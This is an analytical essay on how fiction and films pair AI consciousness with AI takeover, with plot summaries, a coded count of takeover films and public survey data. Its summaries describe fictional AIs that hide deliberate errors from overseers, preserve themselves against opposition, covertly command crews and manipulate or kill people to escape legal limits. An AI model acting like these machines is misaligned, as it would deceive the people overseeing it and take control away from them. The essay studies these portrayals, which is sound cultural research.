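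The humanoids take over the town by offering a free trial. They send one unit to every home and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service. One of Underhill's salesmen calls to resign because his humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. The bank has just received a large deposit from the humanoids and refuses Underhill another loan. On the second evening a humanoid stops him for driving through a red light and explains that they are helping the police until every car has a humanoid driver. Each customer has a good reason to accept the offer, and the humanoids are already running the town by the time anyone sees what the whole town has lost.

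Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, is the humanoids' inventor. He built them after a terrible war to protect people from one another, and he made their central brain tamper-proof so that nobody could turn it into a weapon. The builders of Colossus left out an off switch for much the same reason. The humanoids soon forbid everything that might hurt someone. Sledge builds a device to destroy the central brain from a distance, but it fails. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill, terrified of the same operation, assures his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy. He sits in the car with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

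The humanoids have hardly any will apart from their instruction, though Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, a review of a radio version, describes such operations as lobotomies for people who will not bend to the humanoids' will. They tell Underhill that they exist only to make people safe and happy, and everything they do fits that. They are all parts of one brain, which they say never sleeps or forgets, and Williamson gives no hint that it enjoys its work.

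Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the motto with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and finds the same basic points in both. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law tells it to obey people, except where an order would conflict with the First. Almost everything a person does carries some risk, so a robot that applies the phrase about inaction strictly has a reason to prevent almost everything, and it can ignore an order to stop. In Williamson's later novel about the same robots, the result is a ban on anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*.

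Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads Williamson's novelette as a reply to Asimov. He argues that Williamson looked at Asimov's helpful robots from a different angle instead of going back to the hostile robots of earlier fiction. Asimov's most ambitious story about government by machine, "The Evitable Conflict", appeared in the same magazine three years later.

In that story four great computers, called the Machines, run the world's economy, one for each region. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, notices small failures, such as a plant that has produced too much steel and a canal that is two months behind schedule. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, who dislike the Machines, are disobeying the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, points out that the Machines would account for disobedience as they do for any other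 fact. She concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, because each error has caused one of their opponents to lose a job or some influence.

Calvin explains that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Losing them would harm humanity, so they must protect themselves, even if this slightly harms a few individuals. They keep quiet about this because knowing the truth would hurt people's pride, which also counts as harm. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because there will be no more wars.

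Self-preservation comes last among the Three Laws, but the Machines derive it from the first. Omohundro described self-preservation as an instrumental goal more than half a century later. Nobody in the story asks whether the Machines feel anything, and Calvin's reasoning doesn't depend on the answer. She bases her theory on a handful of suspicious errors, and Byerley has no independent way to check it. If he tried to resist, the Machines would include his resistance in their next calculation.

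The machines in the two stories have nearly identical instructions but interpret "harm" differently. Asimov's machines count loss of self-respect as harm, so they let people believe that humans are still in charge. Williamson's treat unhappiness as a fault in the brain and correct it with surgery.

### A game and a dead man's plan

*WarGames* (1983), directed by John Badham, begins with a drill in which too many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Officials replace the officers with a computer called the WOPR, which constantly simulates wars to find out how to win a real one. But the president still has to order an attack, and the computer doesn't have the launch codes.

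David Lightman, a schoolboy in Seattle, is looking for unreleased computer games when he reaches the WOPR by telephone. He gets in with a password left by its designer, Stephen Falken, who used the name of his dead son, Joshua. David chooses Global Thermonuclear War from a list and plays the Soviet side for a while. After he stops, the program keeps filling the screens at the American command centre with Soviet missiles that don't exist, and the officers there prepare to fire back.

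The FBI arrests David, but he escapes and, with his friend Jennifer, tracks down Falken, who has given up hope of preventing a war, and persuades him to return. Falken convinces the general in charge to wait until the first bases should have been hit, and the bases still answer the telephone. The computer then starts working out the launch codes to finish the game itself. Nobody dares to disconnect it, because the missile silos are set to treat its silence as a sign that an enemy has destroyed it, and to launch. David gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win. It then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, remarks that "the only winning move is not to play", and gives up.

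The objective of a game does the work of a motive. At one point David asks the computer whether this is a game or real, and it replies, "What's the difference?" For the program there isn't one, because a destroyed city changes the score in the same way whether or not anybody lived in it. It has a voice and likes to suggest a game of chess, and Falken calls it Joshua, so viewers may well grow fond of it. But what saves the world is a discovery about strategy. The computer would have gone on if it had found a way to win. (Ronald Reagan saw the film and asked his generals whether such a break-in was possible.)

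The program in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) has even less of a character. Matthew Sobol, a rich designer of computer games, dies of a brain tumour, and a program he has hidden on the internet detects news reports of his death. It kills two of his former programmers with machinery he had prepared. From then on it works much like the opponents in Sobol's games, waiting for an event and then carrying out the matching instruction. It invades companies' computers and threatens to destroy their data if they try to remove it. It also recruits people, partly through the games, and gives them money, tasks and ranks.

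Detective Peter Sebeck investigates the deaths until the program frames him for them. A court sentences him to death, and the execution appears to succeed, but the program's followers revive him. In a recording, Sobol then gives him the task of proving that people still deserve their freedom.

Sobol's plan takes the place of a motive, and his recruits supply the judgement that his scripts lack. Searle's reply that a heat-seeking missile's goal belongs to whoever fired it fits this novel well. But the reply is little help, because Sobol is dead, and the police cannot arrest him or change his mind.

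### Two doubtful cases

In Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), the computer Alpha 60 runs a city in which people may not love or weep. Officials remove words such as "tenderness" from the dictionary, and gunmen shoot offenders at a swimming pool. Lemmy Caution, a secret agent from outside, comes to find the scientist who built the computer. He kills the scientist, destroys Alpha 60 and drives away with the scientist's daughter, Natacha, who is learning to say that she loves him.

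Alpha 60 describes its work as calculating consequences, much like the work of Asimov's Machines. But it also lectures on time and solitude, in the croaking voice of a man with an artificial voice box. As it breaks down, it borrows lines from an essay by Jorge Luis Borges and says that, unfortunately, the world is real and it is Alpha 60. From a person, this would be evidence of self-awareness and some unhappiness, but a computer with the essay in its memory might simply be reciting it.

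Caution defeats the computer, Alpha 60, with a riddle, and warns it that solving the riddle would destroy it by making it his equal and his brother. If he is right, Alpha 60 becomes something like a person only when it loses control of the city, which would reverse the plot in which a machine becomes conscious and then takes control.

AUTO, the autopilot in Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* (2008), looks like an easier case. People left a ruined Earth seven centuries earlier, and their descendants ride around a spaceship on floating chairs, looking at screens, rather like Vashti. When the robot EVE brings back a living plant, the captain wants to take the ship home. AUTO has the plant stolen and locks the captain in his quarters. It is following a secret order from 2110, when an executive of the company that built the ship decided that nobody could clean the Earth and told the autopilots never to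 return. The executive has been dead for centuries, and nobody has cancelled the order. The captain struggles to his feet and switches AUTO to manual, and the ship returns to Earth.

AUTO needs no feelings for any of this, since everything it does follows from an old order. But so many machines in the film have feelings that it would be odd if the autopilot had none. WALL-E, the rubbish-compacting robot who falls in love with EVE, is lonely and brave, and even a small cleaning robot on the ship has a temper. Stanton nevertheless gives AUTO a flat synthetic voice and keeps it to its directive, so the one robot with power shows almost no feeling. The robots whose feelings matter most in the film have hardly any power.

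### *Blindsight*

In all these stories, consciousness is unnecessary. In his novel *Blindsight* (2006), Watts goes further and suggests that a mind might work better without it.

In 2082 thousands of alien probes burn up in the Earth's atmosphere, apparently after photographing the whole planet at once. A ship called *Theseus* sets out for the edge of the solar system to find out who sent the probes. The narrator is Siri Keeton, who had half his brain removed as a child to treat epilepsy. His job is to watch the specialists on board and report home without needing to understand their work. The commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire, one of an extinct species of human predator that scientists have brought back. The crew call the ship's computer the Captain.

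The crew find an enormous object that talks to them by radio and calls itself Rorschach. It has learned fluent English by listening to human signals. The ship's linguist, Susan James, questions it at length and decides that it doesn't understand a word, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Many-armed creatures that the crew call scramblers live inside it. They can solve hard problems, and one hides from a man in plain view by moving only while his eyes are jumping. The crew conclude that scramblers are more intelligent than people and have no consciousness.

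This also explains why Rorschach is hostile. Human speech is full of references to selves and feelings. A mind with no use for either would gain nothing from the effort of decoding it, and could reasonably treat the messages as an attack, like a computer virus.

Fighting breaks out, and Sarasti dies. The Captain then uses Sarasti's body to communicate, and Keeton learns that the computer has been giving orders through Sarasti because people don't like taking orders from machines. It sends Keeton home in a shuttle and blows up the ship and Rorschach. During the decades-long journey, he hears human voices disappear from the radio and suspects that vampires, who may be losing what consciousness they had, have overthrown everyone else. He thinks he could soon be the only conscious being in the universe.

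Reactor's *The Consciousness Glitch* (2010) describes the novel as being about "the failure of humanity and the futility of consciousness". The Captain, a machine, has taken command of the expedition without the crew noticing, and neither Keeton nor the reader ever finds out whether it feels anything.

Watts sets out the argument behind the plot in *Notes and References*, an essay at the back of the book. He begins with how much the brain does unconsciously. In his view, we mostly become aware of decisions after the brain has made them, then approve them and believe we made them consciously. An animal can even keep track of what others intend without reflecting on itself. Watts argues that consciousness is slow and uses energy. It also distracts, since an animal attending to a feeling in its stomach is not watching for predators. He cites laboratory rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate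 their own pleasure centres until they starved. If an unconscious creature could do the same work without these disadvantages, it would eventually outcompete conscious ones.

Some of Watts's evidence is weaker than it looks. Just before publication he added a study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people chose between imaginary cars. When each car had a dozen features, people who had spent a few minutes on puzzles chose better than those who had spent the time thinking about the cars. A much larger replication in 2015 found no such advantage. Watts also cites clever fruit flies that lose to stupid ones when competing for food, though he admits that this shows a disadvantage of intelligence rather than of consciousness. His figures on apes are about which species recognise themselves in mirrors. A robot could pass that test with a camera and a model of its own body, so the test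 measures very basic self-awareness and provides little evidence of experience.

A more serious objection is that if consciousness were such a burden and did so little, natural selection should long ago have replaced the animals that had it with animals that lacked it. Watts raises this himself, says that people who think so are "probably right", and calls the book a thought experiment. But he answers that a dodo could have used the same argument to prove its own fitness shortly before it died out, since selection takes time and never ends.

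The dodo is not a very good comparison. It died out within a century of people settling on its island, because it met new enemies. If other mammals and birds are conscious, as many scientists now think, consciousness has survived for far longer than a century, in a great variety of animals and against every kind of competitor. It might still be a useless by-product, as the sound of the heart is a by-product of pumping blood. But such a by-product puts almost no burden on an animal, and the argument works only if consciousness is a heavy burden.

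The novel is named after blindsight, the medical condition to which a philosopher compared Data, but the condition also raises some difficulty for the novel. People with blindsight generally reach for an unseen object only when someone asks them to guess, so a thirsty patient won't pick up a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field. Perhaps conscious sight is what lets people use visual information without a prompt. Philosophers disagree, because the injury also reduces how much information gets through, and that loss may explain the difference.

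Both objections are weaker against machines. Natural selection could only modify existing brains, but engineers can start from something else, just as they built aircraft without feathers. Even if every intelligent animal needs consciousness, a computer might not. The scramblers are therefore less plausible than the Captain, since they seem like things that must have evolved, or at least descended from something that did.

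Classics of Science Fiction's *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2026) finds the premise much easier to accept now, because billions of people talk to intelligent chatbots that have no conscious self-awareness. "At least we hope they don't," the reviewer adds. The comparison with Rorschach is natural, since chatbots also learned their fluency from human messages. But the example supports the premise only if chatbots really are unconscious, which the reviewer hopes but does not show.

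### Conscious machines that leave or serve

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha. They fall in love. She has some power, since she reads all his email and sends a selection of his letters to a publisher without asking. Later she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 other people at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other operating systems then leave together for somewhere she can't describe. Theodore writes a kind letter to his former wife and goes up to the roof with his friend Amy.

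If Samantha's feelings are real, and Jonze gives the audience little reason to doubt them, they lead her away from people. By the end, she and the other operating systems are far more capable than their owners, and nobody could have overruled their decision to leave, but they have no interest in human affairs. Jonze makes their peaceful departure easier to portray by leaving infrastructure out of the story. If hospitals and power stations had come to depend on the operating systems, their departure would have been a disaster, even though they wished nobody any harm.

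Klara, who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered robot that parents buy as a companion for a child. A sick girl named Josie chooses her from a shop. Klara believes that the Sun, which feeds her, can also heal people. She promises the Sun that she will destroy a machine that pollutes the air, and gives up some of the fluid in her head to do it. Josie's mother secretly plans for Klara to imitate Josie and take her place if the girl dies. Josie recovers after sunlight pours into her room, and she later leaves for college. Klara ends up in a yard for discarded machines, where she sorts through her memories without complaint.

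Readers have stronger evidence of consciousness in Klara's case than in almost any film, because she narrates the novel and describes her own fear and happiness. She also plans, keeps secrets and persuades adults to help her, but all her planning is for Josie. People in the novel have begun to distrust Artificial Friends for being too clever in ways nobody can follow, though readers know from Klara's narration that she is not a threat. A scientist wants to open her up to find out how she thinks, and Josie's mother refuses.

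However, Klara is weaker evidence than she seems, because she has no access to anything more powerful than a car and her makers designed her to care about a child. Ishiguro shows that a conscious machine need not want to rule, but he never gives one the power to do so. Mike, in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, is a better test because he could have ruled and chose not to.

### The hard case of *Neuromancer*

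William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) does not fit easily into any of the four combinations. Case, a ruined hacker, and Molly, a bodyguard, work for Armitage, whose real employer is Wintermute, an artificial intelligence owned by a rich family. The law limits how intelligent such machines may become, and a special police force enforces it. Wintermute wants to remove its own limits and join with a second machine, Neuromancer. It needs hackers to break through the defences and someone to go into the family's house and speak a password that Wintermute itself cannot know.

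Wintermute gets its way by manipulating people. It impersonates the dead, and it kills three of the police officers who arrest Case. When Armitage goes mad, Wintermute kills him too. The break-in succeeds, a daughter of the family speaks the password, and the two machines merge.

Gibson divides the mind between Wintermute, which makes decisions and acts on the world, and Neuromancer, which has the personality. Wintermute has nearly all the obvious agency, while Neuromancer shows most of the signs of an inner life. Wintermute schemes and kills, and Neuromancer tries to prevent their union by tempting Case to stay in an imaginary world with his dead girlfriend. Wintermute's designer built in its longing for freedom.

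Afterwards the combined mind appears on a screen and tells Case that it is now the matrix, the worldwide network through which people reach all their data. When he asks whether it is running the world, it answers that things aren't different, and adds that it has found another of its own kind in signals from a nearby star. Molly has already left Case, who buys a new pancreas and goes back to work.

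Whether this counts as a takeover depends on whether control includes power that goes unused. If the new mind really is the network, it could shut a bank or open a dam and people could hardly overrule it, so it has gained a great deal of control without anyone intending it to. But Gibson never shows it giving an order after the union. The most reasonable reading is that it has immense access and probably has control, but does not govern. Its lack of interest in people explains why Case notices no change, but does not guarantee that it will leave them alone in the future, since nobody could make it do so.

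These works show that fiction doesn't always tie control to consciousness, and Forster's story alone was enough to show it in 1909. Because they are exceptions, they can't show which pattern most audiences have met. Popularity doesn't settle that either, since *Terminator 2* and *WALL-E* each earned more than 500 million dollars worldwide. In *Terminator 2* a machine becomes self-aware and starts a war, while in *WALL-E* an autopilot obeys an old order. Viewers of *WALL-E* probably remember the robot who falls in love better than the autopilot.

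## How often films combine control and consciousness

Finding out how often films combine control with consciousness requires choosing films by a rule fixed beforehand, rather than hand-picking stories, and recording the same facts about each one. The main advantage of such a film corpus is that it includes films people would otherwise overlook. People asked to name a conscious machine in film will say HAL or Skynet. Few will mention the Tin Man in *The Wizard of Oz* (1939) or the lovesick flying robot in *Flubber* (1997), neither of which seeks control.

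Whoever compiles a corpus still has to decide which films to include and how to define the codes, and either decision can determine the result before the counting starts.

### Which films get in

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project on improving robot behaviour, used a language model to list, from memory, works in which a machine behaves well or badly. The list includes *A Trip to the Moon* (1902), which has no thinking machine, and a James Cameron film called *Alien 2*, presumably *Aliens*. Even without these errors, the list could not show how often fictional machines misbehave, because misbehaviour is one of the criteria for inclusion.

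*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) searched the film database IMDb for keywords about robots and artificial intelligence and found 113 films. The keywords can match a film's subject as well as its characters, so the results include *The Imitation Game* (2014), which is about Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking and has no intelligent machine in it.

The most useful list for this question is one that Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, has kept since about 2000. *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema* (Fisher, 2013) includes only machines whose reasoning is artificial. Fisher lists androids grown from living matter separately because, in his view, film-makers simply give them human minds. He also lists cyborgs separately, because they have human brains. The list leaves out television.

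These choices exclude many of the machines in the earlier sections. Čapek's robots would fail the test because they are made of living matter. The hunted replicants of *Blade Runner* (1982) also fail it, though *Blade Runner 2049* (2017) is included because of its hero's computer-generated companion. Data qualifies only because he appears in the *Star Trek* films, while AM, P-1, Mike and Klara exist only in books. The list also stops in 2023 and includes neither the Entity nor MOSS.

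Fisher's reason for leaving out androids is sensible for studying how film-makers imagine non-human thought. But the exclusion is less helpful for counting conscious machines, because it removes many of the characters that audiences are most certain have feelings.

### How Fisher codes a mind

Fisher's *AI and Cinema* reported on 256 films in April 2002. He set aside 36 with cyborgs, 20 with androids and 117 that he had not yet classified, which left 83 with what he called true artificial intelligence. In 46 of these the machine was "mindless", with no self-reflection or self-awareness, and was usually an efficient killer. In the other 37 it had some sort of mind.

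The later list is much longer, with about 435 films, and sorts machines into three levels. LOW means a mindless machine that follows a script or reacts to what it senses. PARTIAL means a machine with some personality or the ability to interact intelligently with people. FULL means a machine that is sentient and conscious, with feelings and so on.

On the simple division, 55 per cent of the films had mindless machines. On the three-level scale, little more than a quarter are LOW. Fisher had added hundreds of films and a middle level for machines that he would previously have had to call either mindless or conscious, so the drop does not show that machines in films became more conscious after 2002.

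The scale also combines properties that are better kept separate. A machine can move from LOW to PARTIAL by gaining agency, a sense of humour, or the ability to talk well. It reaches FULL when it seems to have feelings, but somebody coding hundreds of films can easily mistake a clever, strong-willed machine for a conscious one. The levels are probably best read as a measure of how much like a person the machine seems.

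### A count of control by mind level

The list describes each machine's attitude and role in the plot but has no column for control. The count below, made for this report, is therefore based on those descriptions.

A film counts as a takeover film if a machine takes, or tries to take, control of a whole society, a large network or the world. An attempt to wipe out the human race also counts, since nobody would be left to overrule the machine. Machines that merely carry out someone's orders don't count, and neither do invasions from space or machines that control a single house, prison or ship, which rules out HAL. Fisher's description usually decides the matter. For a few well-known films with vague descriptions, such as *I, Robot*, the plot does. Where an entry has two codes, the higher one applies. (Fisher occasionally writes HIGH or MEDIUM, which are treated here as FULL and PARTIAL.)

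| Highest mind code | Films in the whole list | Takeover films | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | about 175 | 23 | *The Invisible Boy* (1957); *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970); *Logan's Run* (1976); *Nemesis* (1993); *Casshan: Robot Hunter* (1995); *The Matrix* (1999) and its three sequels; *Metropolis* (2001); *Maximum Surge* (2003); *I, Robot* (2004); *Android Apocalypse* (2006); *Meet the Robinsons* (2007); *Battlestar Galactica: The Plan* (2009); *Terminator Salvation* (2009); *Terminator Genisys* (2015); *Singularity* (2017); *2036 Origin Unknown* (2018); *Captain Marvel* (2019); *Superintelligence* (2020); *The Mitchells vs the Machines* (2021); *Space Jam: A New Legacy* (2021) |
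| PARTIAL | about 135 | 11 | *TRON* (1982); *WarGames* (1983); *The Terminator* (1984); *Terminator 2* (1991); *Terminator 3* (2003); *Appleseed Ex Machina* (2007); *Eagle Eye* (2008); *9* (2009); *Eyeborgs* (2009); *TRON: Legacy* (2010); *Robot Apocalypse* (2021) |
| LOW | about 120 | 3 | *Alphaville* (1965); *A.P.E.X.* (1994); *The Terminators* (2009) |

Of the 37 takeover films, 23 (62 per cent) have the code FULL. In the whole list, about 40 per cent of the films contain at least one machine with that code. A film machine that seizes power is therefore more likely than the average film machine to seem conscious, so the films give people some basis for associating the two.

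Of the roughly 175 films with a FULL mind, only 23, or about 13 per cent, are takeover films. In the other seven-eighths, a machine that Fisher regards as sentient does something other than take over. Viewers who think of takeover films first will remember mostly conscious machines, and may wrongly conclude that most conscious machines in films take over.

The others mostly keep people company. Ten *Star Wars* films have the code FULL, and in nine of them Fisher describes the robots' roles as minor, supporting and nearly always comic. Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (2005), is "comic, depressed". In *Heartbeeps* (1981), two household robots fall in love and run away to start a family, and in *Electric Dreams* (1984), the computer becomes jealous of its owner.

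Several of the FULL takeover machines are in family films. *Meet the Robinsons* has a malevolent bowler hat, *The Mitchells vs the Machines* has a vengeful phone assistant, and *Space Jam: A New Legacy* has an algorithm that wants to control everything. A villain for children needs a temper and a grievance, so these films raise the count of conscious machines that seek power. They are poor evidence that anybody thinks power-seeking comes from consciousness.

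Takeovers become more common at each level of the scale, occurring in 2 or 3 per cent of films whose highest code is LOW, about 8 per cent of those with PARTIAL and 13 per cent of those with FULL. The low figure for LOW follows largely from the definition. A machine that only executes a script can rarely conquer a society, and mindless killing machines in films usually belong to somebody. Agency alone can therefore explain the rise from LOW to PARTIAL. Only the smaller rise from PARTIAL to FULL could have much to do with experience, and it depends on the labels that are hardest to defend.

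### How far the labels can be trusted

Fisher codes Colossus as FULL, although nothing in its takeover depends on feeling. Skynet is coded PARTIAL in each of the first three *Terminator* films, even though a character in *Terminator 2* says outright that it becomes self-aware. As a result, the best-known awakening plot in film is missing from the row of the table where most people would look for it. *Terminator Salvation* and *Terminator Genisys* are coded PARTIAL/FULL, which might mean that one code applies to the robots and the other to the master computer, or that Fisher was undecided.

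Other codes are just as debatable. The giant computer in *Gog* is coded FULL, though saboteurs control it, and Alpha 60, which lectures on time and solitude, is coded LOW. Fisher appears to have assigned the codes himself, over many years and for his own interest. Having a second person code the same films independently would show how much the results depend on his judgement.

Some errors would cancel out. If *Terminator 2* and *Terminator 3* moved up to FULL because of the word "self-aware" and *Colossus* moved down, the totals would change only from 23 and 11 to 24 and 10. A consistent bias would matter more. If Fisher coded powerful villains as FULL a little too readily, and eight of the 23 belonged one level lower, the share of FULL minds among takeover films would fall to 40 per cent, the same as in the whole list, and the association would disappear.

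Another weakness is that an entry may describe a different machine from the one that seeks control. For *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the list describes the helpful computer in a hero's suit, coded LOW, and omits Ultron, who tries to destroy humanity. The entry for *WALL-E* describes its hero and not the autopilot. The count excludes both films because their codes are for the wrong machines. It also excludes *I Am Mother* (2019) and *Transcendence* (2014), both coded FULL, because their descriptions are too vague, though a more generous reader would include them.

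Counting each series once leaves 29 takeover stories. If the *Terminator* series keeps the code of its first film, 18 of them are FULL, 8 PARTIAL and 3 LOW. The share coded FULL is 62 per cent, the same as when sequels are counted separately. Sequels distort the rest of the list more, since the *Star Wars* and *Transformers* films alone supply 18 of the entries coded FULL.

Recoding would not show how many of these films have an awakening plot, however. To count them, the list would need to record whether the machine gained its mind before it sought control, and whether the plot gives the mind as the reason. *Logan's Run* and *The Matrix* are in the same row of the table, but in *Logan's Run* the computer is already running the city when the story begins, and nobody asks how that happened.

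### How dark the films are

Fisher also wrote in 2002 that cinema's powerful machines have "largely abnormal" personalities and give an unhealthy picture of society's attitude. Other counts of AI films mainly concern the films' mood, and their results seem hard to reconcile.

In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, the critic Jason Boyd sorted 157 films by how they end. He put 81 under "threat averted", 56 under "no doom" and 20 under "full doom", in which people end up extinct, enslaved or permanently subordinate to a machine. (The essay also mentions a dataset of 61 films, perhaps from an earlier version.) Boyd concludes that films are less pessimistic than they feel, with full doom in roughly one film in nine, though his counts put it closer to one in eight.

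The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If a film counts as dark when its machine becomes a serious danger, whoever wins, then 101 of the 157 are dark, or 64 per cent. The share rises from 13 to 64 per cent only because this definition ignores how the film ends. Boyd's treatment of *The Terminator* shows how much the result depends on the categories. He places it under "averted", then adds "Sort of", because Sarah Connor destroys one robot and the nuclear war is still to come. He defined a category for threats that are still active at the end, but his table of results puts no films in that category.

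Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* examines a third question, how often the AI is the villain. The answer may differ from both of Boyd's figures. The computer in *WarGames* nearly destroys the world without being much of a villain, while Ava's escape in *Ex Machina* involves two deaths but no threat to humanity.

Counts also differ on whether the films are getting darker. In The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, Paula Murphy reports that fear of human-level AI stayed remarkably consistent over time in the more than 50 films she studied. The setting changed, from the Cold War in the 1950s to the space race, then video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Her book, *AI in the Movies* (2024), covers the 1950s to 2020. *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema* includes a similar remark by Fisher, that the portrait of AI had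 hardly changed in 35 years of research and publicity.

A much narrower sample suggests that films have recently portrayed AI more negatively. IMDb tags 186 feature films released from 2014 to 2024 with "artificial intelligence", and the sample consists of the most popular one from each year, eleven in all. In five of the six from 2014 to 2019, including *Interstellar* and *Rogue One*, the machine helps the heroes. The exception is *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Three of the five from 2020 to 2024 present AI as a threat or a means of manipulation: *Superintelligence*, *Don't Look Up* and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*.

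The change from one in six to three in five would disappear if two of the films at the top of the popularity ranking had been different. Five of the eleven are superhero films based on Marvel stories, in which a helpful computer is part of the hero's equipment, and the AI in *Don't Look Up* is a set of social media algorithms with no character. Much of the disagreement with Murphy comes from definitions. She looked for machines with human-level minds, which excludes most suit computers and recommendation systems. Those machines are why the smaller sample looks cheerful in its early part and worried in its later part.

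### Who else coded minds or control

Peiro and his co-authors used a program called Alceste to group passages that used similar words in 565 pages of plot synopses. The program sorted 73 per cent of the text into six classes, which the researchers then named.

| Class | Share of classified text | Typical words | Typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% | grab, shoot, gun, truck | the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* |
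| Support | 22.11% | ship, rebel, battle, planet | the *Star Wars* films |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, future, humanity | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 13.95% | must, need, know, suggest | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
| Rule | 11.78% | says, answer, phone, matrix | the *Matrix* films, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8.28% | computer, president, soviet, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

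The percentages in the table are shares of text, so the 27 per cent for hostile machines is not the proportion of AI films that have one. A long synopsis of a chase adds more to the totals than a short synopsis of a conversation. The method also explains why the *Terminator* films are placed beside *RoboCop* and far from *Colossus*, because Skynet's seizure of the missiles takes up only a few lines of dialogue, while Sarah Connor spends most of the first film running from a gunman. The classes "rule" and "institution" come closest to control and together make up about a fifth of the classified text. None of the six classes is about consciousness, although the article discusses humanity and emotion in *Blade Runner* at length.

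Control is more prominent in two studies by Valdivia Alonso. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) found that rebellious machines tend to be independent artificial general intelligences and that the films they appear in tend to be very violent. Coexistence is more common when AI is part of a story about care or management. This association between rebellion and *capability* fits the rise from LOW to PARTIAL in Fisher's list better than the rise from PARTIAL to FULL.

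Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *AI at war on screen*, found that AI in films about armed conflict appears most often as infrastructure, and that control usually means being able to collect, edit and replay surveillance pictures and logs. The Entity edits such pictures when it removes a man from an airport's cameras. A rule that counted only control of missiles and governments would miss much of the control in these films.

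In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) grouped fictional AIs, rather than films, by shared features and identified four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure systems.

| Count | Sample | Does it code a mind? | Does it code control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, later list | about 435 films | Yes, on three levels | No, but it describes each machine's role |
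| Peiro and colleagues | 113 films | No | Indirectly, through "rule" and "institution" |
| Boyd | 157 films | No | Partly, since "full doom" includes permanent subordination |
| Valdivia Alonso | Mainstream films | General intelligence and independence | Rebellion |
| *AI in the Movies* | More than 50 films | Human-level intelligence is a condition of entry | No separate code |
| Osawa and colleagues | Fictional AIs | Human-likeness, as a type | Infrastructure, as a type |

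Only Fisher's count has a code for consciousness itself, so a lot depends on his labels. The four types offer a small independent check on them. If writers regularly gave the same machine a human personality and control of a power grid, this kind of analysis should group those traits together. Human-like characters and infrastructure systems were separate types, which suggests that it is unusual for a machine to be like Mike, who tells jokes and runs the Moon's air supply.

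## What the public believes about machine minds and machine power

Researchers have to ask people what they expect of real machines, because a count of films shows only what people could have watched. Plenty of people enjoy *The Terminator* without expecting a computer to start a war, and some who have never seen it worry about AI. People's answers depend a good deal on how the questions are worded.

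Three beliefs are easy to confuse: that AI is or will be conscious, that AI could take control of things people now decide for themselves, and that AI would take control *because* it was conscious. The third is the belief behind awakening plots such as Skynet's. A person can expect AI to become conscious and to end up running the economy without thinking the two are related. She would give the same answers to separate survey questions about consciousness and control as someone who holds the third belief.

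### Fear of powerful computers

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and weighted the answers to represent the population. They gave everyone who had heard of AI eight short predictions, including "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Forty-four per cent had come across this idea in the media or in conversation. It concerned 45 per cent and excited 7 per cent, while 30 per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely.

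Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted only scores of 8 to 10 as "likely" and 1 to 3 as "unlikely". More than half of the respondents fell into neither group, so the 30 per cent does not mean that most people dismissed the idea.

Cave and colleagues call this prediction "Uprising", but their respondents never saw that label, and the sentence they read doesn't describe a revolt. Respondents who thought the prediction likely could have imagined computers becoming more powerful than people because they are better at most jobs, because banks and hospitals can't run without them, or because they rebel. The sentence doesn't mention consciousness either, nor does the definition of AI that respondents read beforehand, which is about tasks that normally require human intelligence. The survey is good evidence that many people found powerful computers plausible and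 worrying, but it doesn't show what they thought about machine minds.

Another of the eight predictions, closer to Butler and Forster, was that people might become "over reliant on machines" and no longer need other humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. More people had heard this prediction (55 per cent), more found it concerning (51 per cent), and slightly more thought it likely (35 per cent). Dependence on machines seems to have worried the British public at least as much as defeat by them. However, because the prediction also mentions jobs and relationships, some of the concern was probably about unemployment or loneliness.

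Before defining AI, the researchers asked people how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25 per cent mentioned robots. A robot has a body, so it is easier to imagine rebelling than a program that sets insurance premiums. But people who mention robots do not necessarily expect them to be conscious, since a welding arm in a car factory is also a robot. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and Spielberg's *A.I.* came up more often than *The Terminator*.

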